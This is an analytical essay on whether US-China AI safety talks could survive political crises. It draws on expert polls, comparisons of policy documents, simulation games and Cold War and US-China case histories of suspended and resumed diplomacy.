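Donald Trump imposed tariffs and chip controls on China in his first term, so he can probably open AI talks with less fear of looking weak than a president known as a dove. But the same record gives Chinese officials a reason to suspect that his offer is tactical. American officials would have the same reason to suspect an offer from Xi Jinping if they saw him as a hawk.

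So far the AI commitments have caused neither leader much political trouble at home, because neither the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons nor the 2026 dialogue needed a Senate vote. A more demanding agreement would probably need support in Congress even if it were not a treaty, for example to pass a law requiring American companies to report incidents. The president might then have to win over hawkish legislators, perhaps with tighter chip controls or more money for military AI. Either would give Beijing a new grievance, and its negotiators might mistake a concession to Congress for an attempt to wreck the talks.

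China's legislature does not bargain with its leader as the US Senate does with the president, but Xi may also have to compensate doubters, such as the military or ministries that would have to let outsiders question companies. If he compensated them with a new weapons programme, Washington would see the programme but not the bargain behind it. Research on alliances also suggests that a leader's promise cannot bind a successor with different supporters.

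### What ordinary people think

Nuclear treaties suggest that the public pays little attention to this kind of diplomacy. In a December 2010 Pew survey cited by Kreps and colleagues, taken just before the Senate voted on New START, most Americans supported the treaty, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. Such support may disappear when an opponent gives people a reason to object. An AI agreement about incident thresholds or model testing would be at least as technical, so the few people legislators trust on the subject could matter more than the average voter.

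Wording also affects poll answers. In March 2026, YouGov's *Hawk-Dove Experiment* (2026) surveyed 1,107 American adults about the use of military force. Overall, 14 percent said they leaned towards using force frequently, but 20 percent called themselves hawks. Among men, the figures were 13 and 25 percent. The overall shift is modest given the survey's 3.9-point margin of error, but the labels alone seem to have changed some people's answers. Questions about "cooperating with China on AI" and "preventing AI accidents together with China" might well produce different majorities for the same policy.

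Researchers can run experiments of this kind in China too. For *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, Myrick and Wang surveyed people there to learn how greater awareness of America's partisan divisions affects attitudes towards Chinese foreign policy. The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page lists a 2025 article by Quek and Bell, who ran parallel experiments in both countries on the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures frighten another. Neither experiment was about AI. A similar study on AI could ask people in both countries whether they support the same incident channel, after telling half of them that a collision had happened near Taiwan the week before. The difference in support between the two halves would measure how much a shock reduces support for talks.

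### Thirteen experts

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat working on AI safety, asked 13 experts which subjects an official US-China dialogue could handle. He published the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met. Seven of the experts were former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six were involved in unofficial, or Track 2, work on AI safety.

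They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on two questions. Feasibility meant how likely official talks were to make real headway on a topic, considering the many ways in which such dialogues fail. Value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Four topics came out on top when Kimmel combined the two ratings:

- the risk that current or near-future models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
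- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists
- nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already reached an agreement

Kimmel's explanation for the first three is that experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align. He would start with a working group that does easy information sharing first and takes on harder cooperation later.

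Both groups thought cooperation on these issues valuable, but they disagreed about what was possible. The former officials, who had negotiated with Beijing, gave only two topics a better than 50 percent chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The second did not make the combined list, so the former officials rated three of the four leading topics at 50 percent or lower. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

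The officials may be more pessimistic because they have watched talks fail after events such as Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The Track 2 participants may know more about the technology, or they may have chosen this work because they already believed it could succeed. We can't tell from the poll which group is right. Both groups' answers also partly reflect the question's wording, because everyone was reminded of failure before being asked about success.

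Thirteen people are too few for small differences between topics to mean much. If one of the seven officials had rated a topic 4 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points on a five-point scale, which could change the topic's rank. Kimmel does not explain how he turned a five-point rating into a percentage, so "higher than 50 percent" is hard to interpret. The gap between the groups appears on nearly all twelve topics, but the twelve results are not independent evidence, because the same people rated every topic and an optimist will tend to give high scores throughout.

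How the participants were chosen matters more than the arithmetic. Kimmel found the officials through his own professional contacts, and the Track 2 participants through contacts and referrals. People who know one another are likely to have similar experiences and opinions. The officials were also all American, so their ratings reflect what Americans think Beijing would accept. Former Chinese diplomats might have found other topics feasible and blamed Washington for different failures.

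A larger survey suggests that Washington's China specialists hold more varied views than seven people can represent. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500. They found a noticeable range of opinion, although many participants described pressure to take tougher positions, which some called "hawkflation". This pressure could make officials rate cooperation lower than they privately would, but people who have left government may feel it less.

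The poll is most useful for choosing which topics to discuss first, and it would be reasonable to try biological and chemical misuse before a pause in AI training. The poll does not show that a dialogue on misuse would survive a crisis over Taiwan, because respondents gave their opinions about shocks in general, at a time when none was under way.

### What the two governments have written

Kimmel took some of his topics from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). That study compared documents instead of asking people. It used 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. Researchers fluent in both languages read the government policies, company white papers and reports on new models line by line and extracted 430 passages on AI risks and ways of governing them. They called the overlap on a subject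 strong if most or all of the material showed agreement, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if the two countries mostly understood the subject differently.

They found strong overlap on making AI systems transparent to users and reliable, on using AI itself to improve safety, and on consulting companies, scientists and other groups. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model testing and several other subjects, and weak on privacy, liability and the disclosure of information. Set beside Kimmel's poll, the documents give only partial support to his leading topics:

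| Topic | Kimmel's former officials | Siddiqui's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological and similar weapons | 50 percent or lower | Moderate overlap, stronger than for other dangerous capabilities |
| Non-state actors | 50 percent or lower | No separate category, but both countries want to stop the theft of models |
| Nuclear risk | Above 50 percent | No category for control of nuclear weapons |
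| Repairing open-source software | Above 50 percent | Strong overlap on using AI for safety, moderate on cybersecurity |

Two governments can agree to discuss the chemical weapons risks of AI and still mean different things by them. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model would help someone build a weapon beyond what the internet already offers. A test by a Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals under illegal content, together with gambling and pornography. One draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped them. Negotiators who agreed to "test for chemical risks" would still have to decide whether to measure what a model will write or what a criminal could do with it.

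Almost half of the Chinese passages come from companies, while about 85 percent of the American ones come from the federal executive branch, so some of the apparent differences between the countries may be differences between companies and governments. Many of the American passages come from the Biden order, which Trump later rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues expect much of American policy to continue anyway, especially on export controls and technical standards, but they acknowledge that the details will change.

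Shared language shows where a conversation could start, but they warn that it does not show which conversation would be most valuable. They recommend that the governments themselves discuss capabilities relevant to national security, and that separate talks on technical standards for commercial products exclude these capabilities. That division could help the standards talks survive a shock, because a military dispute would give officials less reason to stop engineers from discussing reliability. However, the subjects with the strongest overlap are mostly not the ones that could cause a catastrophe.

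### Forty-three simulated races

Poll respondents predict what others will do, while players in a simulation game have to make choices themselves, under pressure and with incomplete information. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build extremely powerful AI. The sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024.

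Players usually split into four teams, two representing the American and Chinese governments and two representing technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research capacity, openly or in secret. A facilitator then works out the consequences, partly by rolling dice. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked on AI or its governance, or were training to.

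Players agreed to slow down or jointly develop the most advanced AI in only a few games, and at least one party usually cheated. Less ambitious cooperation was more common, and companies often set up a joint body for safety research midway through a game. The two governments cooperated more easily with their own companies than with each other. No team delayed releasing its most advanced system because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

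Cooperation broke down when teams stole one another's research, or signed a treaty and carried on working in secret. Governments that began negotiating only near the end ran out of time, and a side that was losing the race sometimes attacked the side that was ahead. American elections were another common cause of breakdown. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new president often abandoned earlier commitments, and other teams stopped trusting American promises.

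In about a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan, mainly for its chip factories, and seized them. This slowed AI development and increased mistrust but seldom decided the outcome. The games suggest that a change of government or hidden cheating may threaten an AI agreement as much as a military crisis does.

Events since then only partly fit the pattern about elections, because the Trump administration first neglected AI talks with China and later agreed to a standing dialogue. The players may have underestimated how far the same president can change course, or how much more political freedom a hawkish president has to negotiate than a dovish one.

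A game cannot show how often governments would cheat, because its rules influence how often players do. For example, Intelligence Rising had an optional step in which the facilitator privately asked each party to a treaty whether it would comply or defect. The designers also built the game so that companies would outpace governments that failed to regulate early, which makes the finding that governments react too slowly less informative. A session also ends after a few hours, whereas dealings between Washington and Beijing have no agreed end. Many of the defections came near the end of the game, when a team had little to lose by cheating, as in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

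The players' backgrounds matter too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the Chinese team tended to act more predictably and responsibly than the American one. But 34 of the sessions took place in Britain, the United States or continental Europe, one in Singapore and eight entirely online, so this may mainly reflect how Western players imagine China. Five sessions were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members already tend to worry about AI risks. Even these players found it hard to cooperate, which is some evidence that good intentions are not enough, though they were also playing to win.

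The evidence comes from the memories of three facilitators, who had also helped design the game and write the paper. They completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge these biases, and a colleague who had not run any sessions led their discussion to compare notes. Their most useful observation may be that the best outcomes followed early recognition of the problem, trust built over years and strong verification. However, the game made defection harder when players had put more effort into verification, so the benefit of verification was built into its design.

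A newer exercise, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), replaced human players with leading AI models, which ran fictional states in simulated nuclear crises. It found systematic differences between the models. The paper compares Claude's management of escalation to sophisticated human behaviour in a crisis, and GPT's optimism to wishful thinking. It calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", and models playing against one another can't show whether Trump and Xi would keep an agreement. The results would be more relevant if governments used such models to assess threats, because the choice of model could then affect whether a government treated an AI incident as an accident or an attack.

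## Case histories: security talks that crises interrupted

American, Soviet and Chinese leaders have often had to decide whether to keep talking to a nuclear rival during a crisis. Some cancelled summits, walked out of conferences or refused telephone calls. Others went ahead with meetings that their own advisers expected to be cancelled. Their choices, and when contact resumed, are better evidence of what might happen to AI talks than a simulation game is.

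### Paris, 1960

On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower was due to meet the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and the leaders of Britain and France in Paris fifteen days later. The agenda covered divided Germany, arms control and a possible nuclear test ban, according to *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*, a history by the State Department's Office of the Historian. TIME's *Foreign News* reported that test-ban negotiators in Geneva had already come close to agreement.

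CQ Almanac's *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* (1960) follows the crisis day by day. Khrushchev announced on 5 May that a plane had come down but kept quiet about its captured pilot. The State Department suggested it was a weather plane whose pilot had lost consciousness. Two days later Khrushchev revealed that the pilot was alive and had confessed. Washington then admitted to a probable spy flight but denied having authorised it. That left Khrushchev free to blame Eisenhower's subordinates until 11 May, when Eisenhower took full responsibility. By Kydd and Walter's reasoning about trust, his admission made matters worse because it showed that Eisenhower was in control.

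In Paris, Khrushchev demanded that the United States condemn the flights, renounce them and punish those responsible. Eisenhower said he had stopped the flights but could not bind his successor. Khrushchev replied that "international relations cannot be built on the term of this or that official". The summit ended on its second day.

Khrushchev withdrew Eisenhower's invitation to Moscow, but said the test-ban talks would continue and promised not to force the dispute over Berlin before a new summit. He proposed holding that summit in six to eight months, which suggested he wanted to meet the next American president, and he met John F. Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. Broader disarmament talks collapsed in June 1960, partly because of the strain. The test-ban negotiators continued, but their governments did not sign a partial ban until 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

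Eisenhower accused Khrushchev of coming to Paris solely to sabotage the meeting. But Charles Bohlen, an American adviser who was in the room, reported that Khrushchev had called the flight a matter of Soviet internal politics, seemed ill at ease and paid close attention to his defence minister. If Bohlen read him correctly, Khrushchev was driven more by fear of hard-liners at home than by a wish to sabotage the meeting.

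### Czechoslovakia and the delayed arms talks

According to the Office of the Historian, President Lyndon Johnson spent his last two years in office pressing Moscow for an agreement on strategic weapons, while Soviet leaders held back by linking it to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. By August 1968 the two sides had agreed to begin talks, and the White House planned to announce on August 21 that Johnson would meet the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. The evening before, the Soviet ambassador told Johnson that Soviet-led troops were entering Czechoslovakia. The CIA's *From Washington Post, Friday, 23 Aug 1968* (1968) records that Johnson's Secretary of State was at that moment telling a party committee to expect early arms talks.

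Johnson called off the announcement. He had foreseen the problem, and CAFE's *A Shattering Moment* quotes his memoir as saying that drastic events in Czechoslovakia would derail the talks "at least for a time". Fred Frommer, writing for the History Channel, notes that Johnson took no other significant action against Moscow. Johnson feared nuclear war and still wanted Soviet help with the Vietnam peace talks.

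The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969, 15 months after the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. The invasion stopped President Johnson from holding the talks, and the change of president prolonged the delay. An Office of the Historian index to the diplomatic documents of 1968 lists Soviet interest in a summit late that year and opposition to it from Richard Nixon, who had just won the presidential election. Nixon then spent months reviewing arms policy, and the Soviet government did not settle on a date until October 1969.

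The weapons changed in the meantime. In August 1968 the United States had first flight-tested missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target, and it began deploying them in June 1970. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, did not limit the number of warheads on a missile. An earlier start to the talks might not have produced a limit, since the Pentagon wanted these missiles, but negotiators would have been discussing a weapon still in testing.

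### A summit that went ahead

Brezhnev had at least as good a reason to cancel in 1972 as Khrushchev had in 1960. On 8 May, two weeks before he was due in Moscow, Nixon announced that the US Navy was mining Haiphong, the main port of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. American bombs had already hit Soviet merchant ships there in April. Nixon considered cancelling the summit himself so that Brezhnev could not humiliate him as Khrushchev had humiliated Eisenhower.

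The Soviet government protested but still received Nixon. On 26 May he and Brezhnev signed the first SALT agreement and a treaty limiting defences against missiles. The two countries' navies had agreed the day before on rules to prevent incidents at sea.

Brezhnev had a lot to lose by cancelling. West Germany's parliament was about to vote on a treaty accepting Europe's post-war borders, and a crisis could have led to its rejection. The Soviet Union also feared an American partnership with China, which Nixon had visited in February. Neither concern was about arms control. In 1960 Khrushchev kept the talks that promised a result and gave up a summit from which even Eisenhower expected little more than an easing of tension. What each leader stood to lose by cancelling explains his decision better than the size of the provocation.

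### Afghanistan and the missile walkout

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed a second treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the vote never took place. He might have lost it even without the invasion.

Both governments nevertheless stayed close to the treaty's main limits until 1986. As a candidate, Ronald Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed, but as president he promised not to undercut it as long as Moscow showed the same restraint. In 1985 he ordered an older missile submarine dismantled when a new one would have put the United States over a limit. American military planners also feared that the Soviet Union could add warheads faster if neither side was limited. Each side could count many of the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite. The two governments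 still had serious disputes, including over American charges that Moscow had encoded missile-test data and deployed a forbidden new missile. Reagan cited Soviet violations when he abandoned the limits.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Reagan denounced the attack but sent his negotiators back to Geneva, where they were discussing intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), missiles that could hit targets across Europe. The Soviet delegation walked out of those talks in November, when the first new American missiles reached West Germany. In December the Soviets also ended a round of talks on long-range weapons without setting a date for the next. The INF negotiators had been arguing about that missile deployment, so the walkout was a failure of bargaining, not the effect of an outside shock.

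The walkout also failed as a tactic, because the deployments continued. The two sides opened new talks in March 1985, nearly 16 months after the walkout. By then Moscow badly wanted to restrain American work on defences in space. Mikhail Gorbachev later separated the European missiles from the rest of the agenda, and in 1987 he and Ronald Reagan signed a treaty that abolished them.

### Belgrade and Hainan

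In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China suspended military contacts and barred US Navy ships from Hong Kong until September. But two days after the bombing, a Chinese delegation that included military officers began a visit to the United States to discuss air traffic control, according to *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014), a history written for the US Congress. On 18 May the delegation received a briefing at an American air force base.

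Washington apologised and in July agreed to pay 4.5 million dollars for the Chinese casualties. Beijing wanted an agreement on China's entry into the World Trade Organization, and the two governments resumed those negotiations in September and finished them in November. Beijing did not restore the annual defence talks, which Washington wanted, until January 2000, more than eight months after the bombing.

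After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan on 1 April 2001, the United States made most of the cuts to military contacts between the two countries. China had detained the 24 American crew members and ignored Washington's calls. A Pentagon memo of 30 April outlined a suspension of contacts with the Chinese military. The White House objected, so Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved contacts case by case and ruled out visits by ships and aircraft. The formal defence talks did not resume until late 2002.

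Officers from both sides did meet in Guam in September 2001 to discuss how to avoid another collision. They met under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, which Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official, had called a success less than a year before the crash. Kan points out that the agreement committed the two militaries only to hold meetings and contained no procedure for communicating in a crisis. The September 2026 announcement on AI incidents left a similar gap.

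### The cyber working group

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. China's response was narrow. It suspended a joint working group on cyber issues that had existed for about a year, but the annual defence talks went ahead, and that summer the Chinese navy joined the large American-led exercise near Hawaii for the first time.

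The working group never met again. In September 2015, while the United States was considering sanctions, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its companies. They also set up a new ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, which first met that December, more than 18 months after the suspension.

Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, because neither government trusted the other to judge the "intent" on which it depended. The evidence on whether it changed behaviour is mixed. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that successful intrusions by groups based in China had fallen, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, around the time of the indictments and before the pledge. By 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency was saying that China had broken the pledge. The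 indictments may have stopped one dialogue but helped bring about a better-focused one. Exposure by private companies and Xi's reorganisation of his military could also explain the decline in intrusions.

### Pelosi, the balloon and the arms sales

Three days after Nancy Pelosi arrived in Taiwan in August 2022, China announced eight steps in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled talks between regional commanders, annual defence policy talks and maritime safety meetings. It suspended cooperation on illegal immigrants, criminal cases, cross-border crime and drugs, and talks on climate change. The Diplomat's *China Suspends Military Dialogues, Climate Change Talks With US* (2022) noted that these were priorities of the Biden administration.

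The channels reopened at different times. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to resume climate talks in November 2022, but restored the military talks and the work on drugs only when they met again a year later. The defence policy talks took place in January 2024, and the regional commanders first spoke in September 2024 (Shattuck, 2026, *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*). OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the cancellation and the second Biden-Xi meeting, so an equally long break in AI talks could leave negotiators discussing outdated systems.

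One negotiation continued that month. On 26 August 2022, American and Chinese regulators signed an agreement that let US inspectors examine the firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. Without that access, a US law would have forced many of those companies off American stock exchanges. Beijing had resisted the inspections for years on grounds of secrecy, but it agreed to them three weeks after cancelling talks meant to prevent accidents between the two navies.

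The United States and China both refused contact during the balloon crisis of February 2023. Washington postponed a visit to Beijing by Secretary of State Antony Blinken, who made the trip in June, and Beijing then declined a call from the US defence secretary. Beijing later also objected to US sanctions on the Chinese defence minister then in office. The two countries' defence ministers did not hold talks until April 2024.

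On 17 July 2024 China said it had put off further talks on nuclear arms control because of continued American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had met only once, in November 2023, for their first formal dialogue on the subject in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reports that after that meeting the US government approved four arms packages for Taiwan, worth just over $1 billion in total. Congress also provided $2 billion to finance weapons for the island.

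The sales may not have been the whole cause. *Arms control consultations with US halted* (Wang, 2024) reported that a Chinese spokesman announced the decision only after American officials had told reporters that Beijing had declined a second meeting. *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US* (Kulacki, 2024) argues that the November meeting had disappointed both delegations. The Americans wanted to learn about China's nuclear forces but heard nothing new, and the Chinese saw no sign that Washington would give up "strategic competition". Kimmel's explanation is that Beijing is building towards nuclear parity and does not want to negotiate while it is behind. China was also reluctant long before these sales. In 2007 a Pentagon official told Congress that the Chinese military had not responded to an agreement, made at a summit the year before, to discuss nuclear arms.

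The two governments could still agree on nuclear risk after the suspension. Four months later, Biden and Xi issued their statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, which did not require either government to reveal how many weapons it had.

### The episodes compared

The table adds one case, the American suspension of military contacts with China after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. The last column gives the most likely reason talks resumed, though identifying that reason is often a matter of judgement.

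| Event | What stopped | What went on | Length of the break | What restarted contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 shot down, 1960 | Paris summit; Eisenhower's visit to Moscow | Test-ban talks | About 13 months between summits | A new US president |
| Invasion of Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Opening of arms talks | Private soundings about a summit | 15 months | End of Nixon's review; Soviet agreement on a date |
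| Mining of Haiphong, 1972 | Nothing | Moscow summit | None | Not needed |
| Invasion of Afghanistan, 1979 | Senate vote on SALT II | Treaty's main limits, until 1986 | Never ratified; new strategic talks after 30 months | A new US proposal |
| Missile deployment, 1983 | INF and long-range weapons talks | Work on improving the hotline | Nearly 16 months | Soviet concern about defences in space |
| Killings in Beijing, 1989 | US military contacts and arms sales | Secret visits by US envoys | About 4 years | President Clinton's decision to re-engage |
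| Belgrade bombing, 1999 | Military contacts | Air traffic visit | 8 months | Compensation; trade agreement |
| Hainan collision, 2001 | Most military contacts | Contacts approved case by case | 5 months for safety talks, about 20 for defence talks | Need to prevent another collision; leaders' meetings |
| Hacking indictments, 2014 | Cyber working group | Naval exercise; defence talks | 18 months | Threat of sanctions; Xi's state visit |
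| Pelosi's visit, 2022 | Eight military and civilian channels | Talks on company audits | 3 to 25 months | Two meetings between Biden and Xi |
| Balloon, 2023 | Blinken's visit; defence ministers' contacts | Some civilian diplomacy | 4 months for the visit, 14 for the ministers | Preparations for a summit |
| Arms sales to Taiwan, 2024 | Nuclear arms control talks | Other military talks | No second round by the end of 2024 | None by then |

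### What governments cut first

In a crisis, governments usually start by cancelling upcoming meetings that the public can see, such as summits, ministerial visits and scheduled military talks. Cancelling one takes only an announcement, and the other side cannot prevent it. Governments rarely start by abandoning an arrangement that already benefits them, such as the SALT II limits.

Crises have interrupted military dialogues more often than other US-China talks, and both governments have suspended them. Washington did so in 1989 and again, less completely, in 2001. Beijing did so after the Belgrade bombing, after announcements of arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010, and after Pelosi's visit. A military grievance makes military talks an obvious target, but it does not fully explain the choice, since Beijing also cut climate talks in 2022 while continuing the audit negotiations.

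A channel's importance for safety has not protected it from cancellation. In September 2001 the two militaries resumed contact through talks under the maritime safety agreement, but in August 2022 Beijing cancelled talks under the same agreement. The 2001 collision was a hazard shock for those talks because it was exactly the kind of accident the agreement was meant to prevent, so both militaries had a practical reason to meet. Pelosi's visit gave them no such reason. An AI incident channel might likewise resume quickly after an AI accident but be suspended during a dispute over Taiwan.

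### A cheap way to protest

Governments can suspend talks to show displeasure without military action or tariffs. Johnson did little else in response to the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, but after the invasion of Afghanistan, Carter also restricted grain sales and led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics, both of which hurt Americans too.

Cancelling a meeting in protest is weak evidence of how far a government would go over Taiwan, because one that cared only moderately about the island could do the same. China's missile launches and exercises around Taiwan in 2022 were stronger evidence of its resolve. In Shattuck's view, the cancellations served another purpose, because Beijing understood that losing the talks would hurt the United States more than China. Kan describes how the Chinese military then uses the timing of a resumption as leverage. She also reports the view that American officials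 give Beijing this leverage by showing how much they value the contacts.

Some Chinese officials would deny that they are trading in access. In 2011 Chen Zhou, a researcher at a Chinese military academy, said Western militaries see transparency as the basis for trust, whereas China's sees trust as the condition for transparency. If Beijing sincerely holds that view, suspending talks after a breach of trust follows from principle. It is hard to tell this principle from a bargaining tactic, because both lead to suspended talks. One sign of a tactic is that a government suspends talks on the subjects its rival wants to discuss and continues those it wants itself, as Beijing did in August 2022.

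The United States has also used talks as leverage in other disputes. Nixon told his defence secretary that Moscow must not expect cooperation in one area while exploiting tension in another, and he threatened to cancel a summit to get Moscow to reduce its support for North Vietnam. Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson disagreed, comparing each negotiation to a separate spin of a roulette wheel, with no necessary connection to the next. Shattuck, who recounts this debate, urges Beijing to adopt something like Thompson's view and keep talks on AI and nuclear risk separate from the dispute over Taiwan. He thinks Beijing is especially likely to target AI talks because the Trump administration wants them.

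Under his advice, Beijing would give up leverage and get little in return. A mutual promise would be more balanced. Beijing would keep the AI channel open after an arms sale to Taiwan, and Washington would keep it open after a spying scandal or a crackdown in China. Neither government's record makes such a promise easy to believe, but it would be more credible if each had something of its own to lose, as Chinese companies did over the audits. Kimmel argues that support from leaders gives officials the political cover to do practical work, but when leaders publicly praise the AI talks, they also show the other side what to suspend.

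Suspending talks can also hurt the side that walks out. The Soviet delegation left Geneva in 1983 over American missiles and returned with those missiles still in place. Any government that left AI talks to protest chip controls would run the same risk, since Washington could keep the controls and continue developing models without having to answer questions about them.

### Do technical and legal channels last longer?

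Low-profile technical exchanges have sometimes continued during military crises. In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan's ports, and the United States sent two aircraft carriers. Kan's chronology shows that the Pentagon's head of health affairs was in China during those days, where he signed an agreement on medical exchanges. American mapping specialists arrived in April to plan a joint survey. The air traffic delegation of 1999 is another example.

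Beijing cut the cyber working group, the climate talks and the maritime safety meetings, even though they were technical too. Besides their subject, the medical and mapping visits had the advantage that few people knew about them, so cancelling them would have sent no message. The cyber group was public and dealt with the conduct named in the indictments. AI talks will be hard to keep quiet when presidents announce them, but working groups under the main dialogue could meet without publicity.

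Legal force also has not reliably determined which arrangements survived a crisis. The US-Soviet commission created by the 1972 agreements to handle compliance complaints continued to meet after the walkout of 1983, and the two navies kept up their yearly meetings on incidents at sea after the invasion of Afghanistan. But the SALT II limits lasted for years although the treaty was never ratified, while on-site inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic and never restarted because Russia refused to resume them, even though the treaty was then in force.

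The arrangements that lasted gave both governments benefits they would not want to lose. SALT II gave each side a limit on the other's missiles, and the naval agreement set rules for ships that encountered each other every week. A treaty can still help by fixing dates and duties in advance, so a government has to break a rule to stay away. For AI, a modest exchange that both countries use every month, such as warnings about newly discovered software flaws, would probably survive a crisis better, whatever its legal status, than an annual meeting of senior officials.

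### The bias of famous cases

Most of these episodes are famous because talks stopped, so a list of them makes crises seem to end talks more often than they do. It can also make a crisis seem decisive when the talks were already failing, as the 2024 nuclear talks may have been.

One way to reduce the bias is to follow a single channel through good years and bad. Kan lists every round of the annual US-China defence talks from their start in 1997 to 2014. There were 15 rounds in 18 years, with none in 1999, 2001, 2003 or 2008. The Belgrade bombing, the Hainan collision and an announcement of arms sales to Taiwan account for at most three of those gaps, and the 2008 sales may have come too late in the year to have caused one. The talks went ahead in 2009, when Chinese vessels harassed American survey ships, in 2010, despite another suspension over arms sales, and in 2014, despite the indictments.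 No talks took place in three of these six troubled years, compared with only one of the other 12. A shock thus made a missed year much more likely, but the talks always resumed. Which years count as troubled is open to argument, and other channels may have done worse.

A count of meetings also doesn't measure their quality. At the maritime safety talks of October 2010, American officers complained about dangerous manoeuvres by Chinese ships and aircraft. The Chinese officers answered that accidents were impossible and that any future collision would be the United States' fault.

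## Case histories: crises that led to agreements

Some well-known agreements between hostile governments followed a disaster or a near-disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, governments on both sides of the Cold War adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents. On this evidence, a shock that frightens both the United States and China could bring them closer to an agreement on AI.

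### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon explained why a crisis can change policy after years of argument have failed. He thought governments act when three things coincide: leaders accept that there is a problem, experts have a workable solution ready, and the political mood favours action. He called this a policy window. These windows close quickly, so Kingdon gave much of the credit for policy changes to "policy entrepreneurs", people who have long promoted a solution and attach it to the current problem.

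The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, fits his theory well. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer, and manufacturers resisted regulation for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. By then the UN's environment programme had built a framework for negotiations, the chemical company DuPont was developing substitutes, and the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, supported limits. Governments signed the protocol in 1987.

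Kingdon studied policymaking within the United States, but in talks between rivals a policy window has to open for both governments at once, and an event that alarms one may please the other. The theory also explains past events better than it predicts new ones, because when a crisis changes nothing, a historian can always find that a ready solution or the right political mood was missing.

### The Chatham House paper

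*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published in March by the London policy institute Chatham House, applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible for now. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it has no reason to accept limits from abroad. China cannot accept outside inspectors who would see its models. Most governments also know much less about the technology than the companies do. A serious crisis could make inaction worse for governments than cooperation, and give leaders enough authority to override the people who normally block a deal.

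Six months later, after several alarming AI incidents, Washington and Beijing agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. This is consistent with the argument, although neither is a binding rule.

Wilkinson and colleagues interviewed crisis experts and compared three crises from other fields. The 2007–08 financial crisis produced the most international change. All the major economies faced bank failures at once, and their central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond. Governments turned a weaker forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital requirements for banks. Poorer countries had little say in these rules.

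In the second crisis, in May 2017, a malicious program called WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded ransoms. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyber emergencies, but little changed internationally because no institution had the job of responding. By 2015, UN experts had already developed norms against states attacking hospitals and similar targets. The paper credits WannaCry with clarifying these norms, but at most the attack helped to reinforce them.

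The third crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic, had the scale and urgency to force cooperation, but governments competed for vaccines and blamed one another. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when:

- its cause is clear
- it harms all the major powers about equally
- it happens in a field where people already trust technical experts
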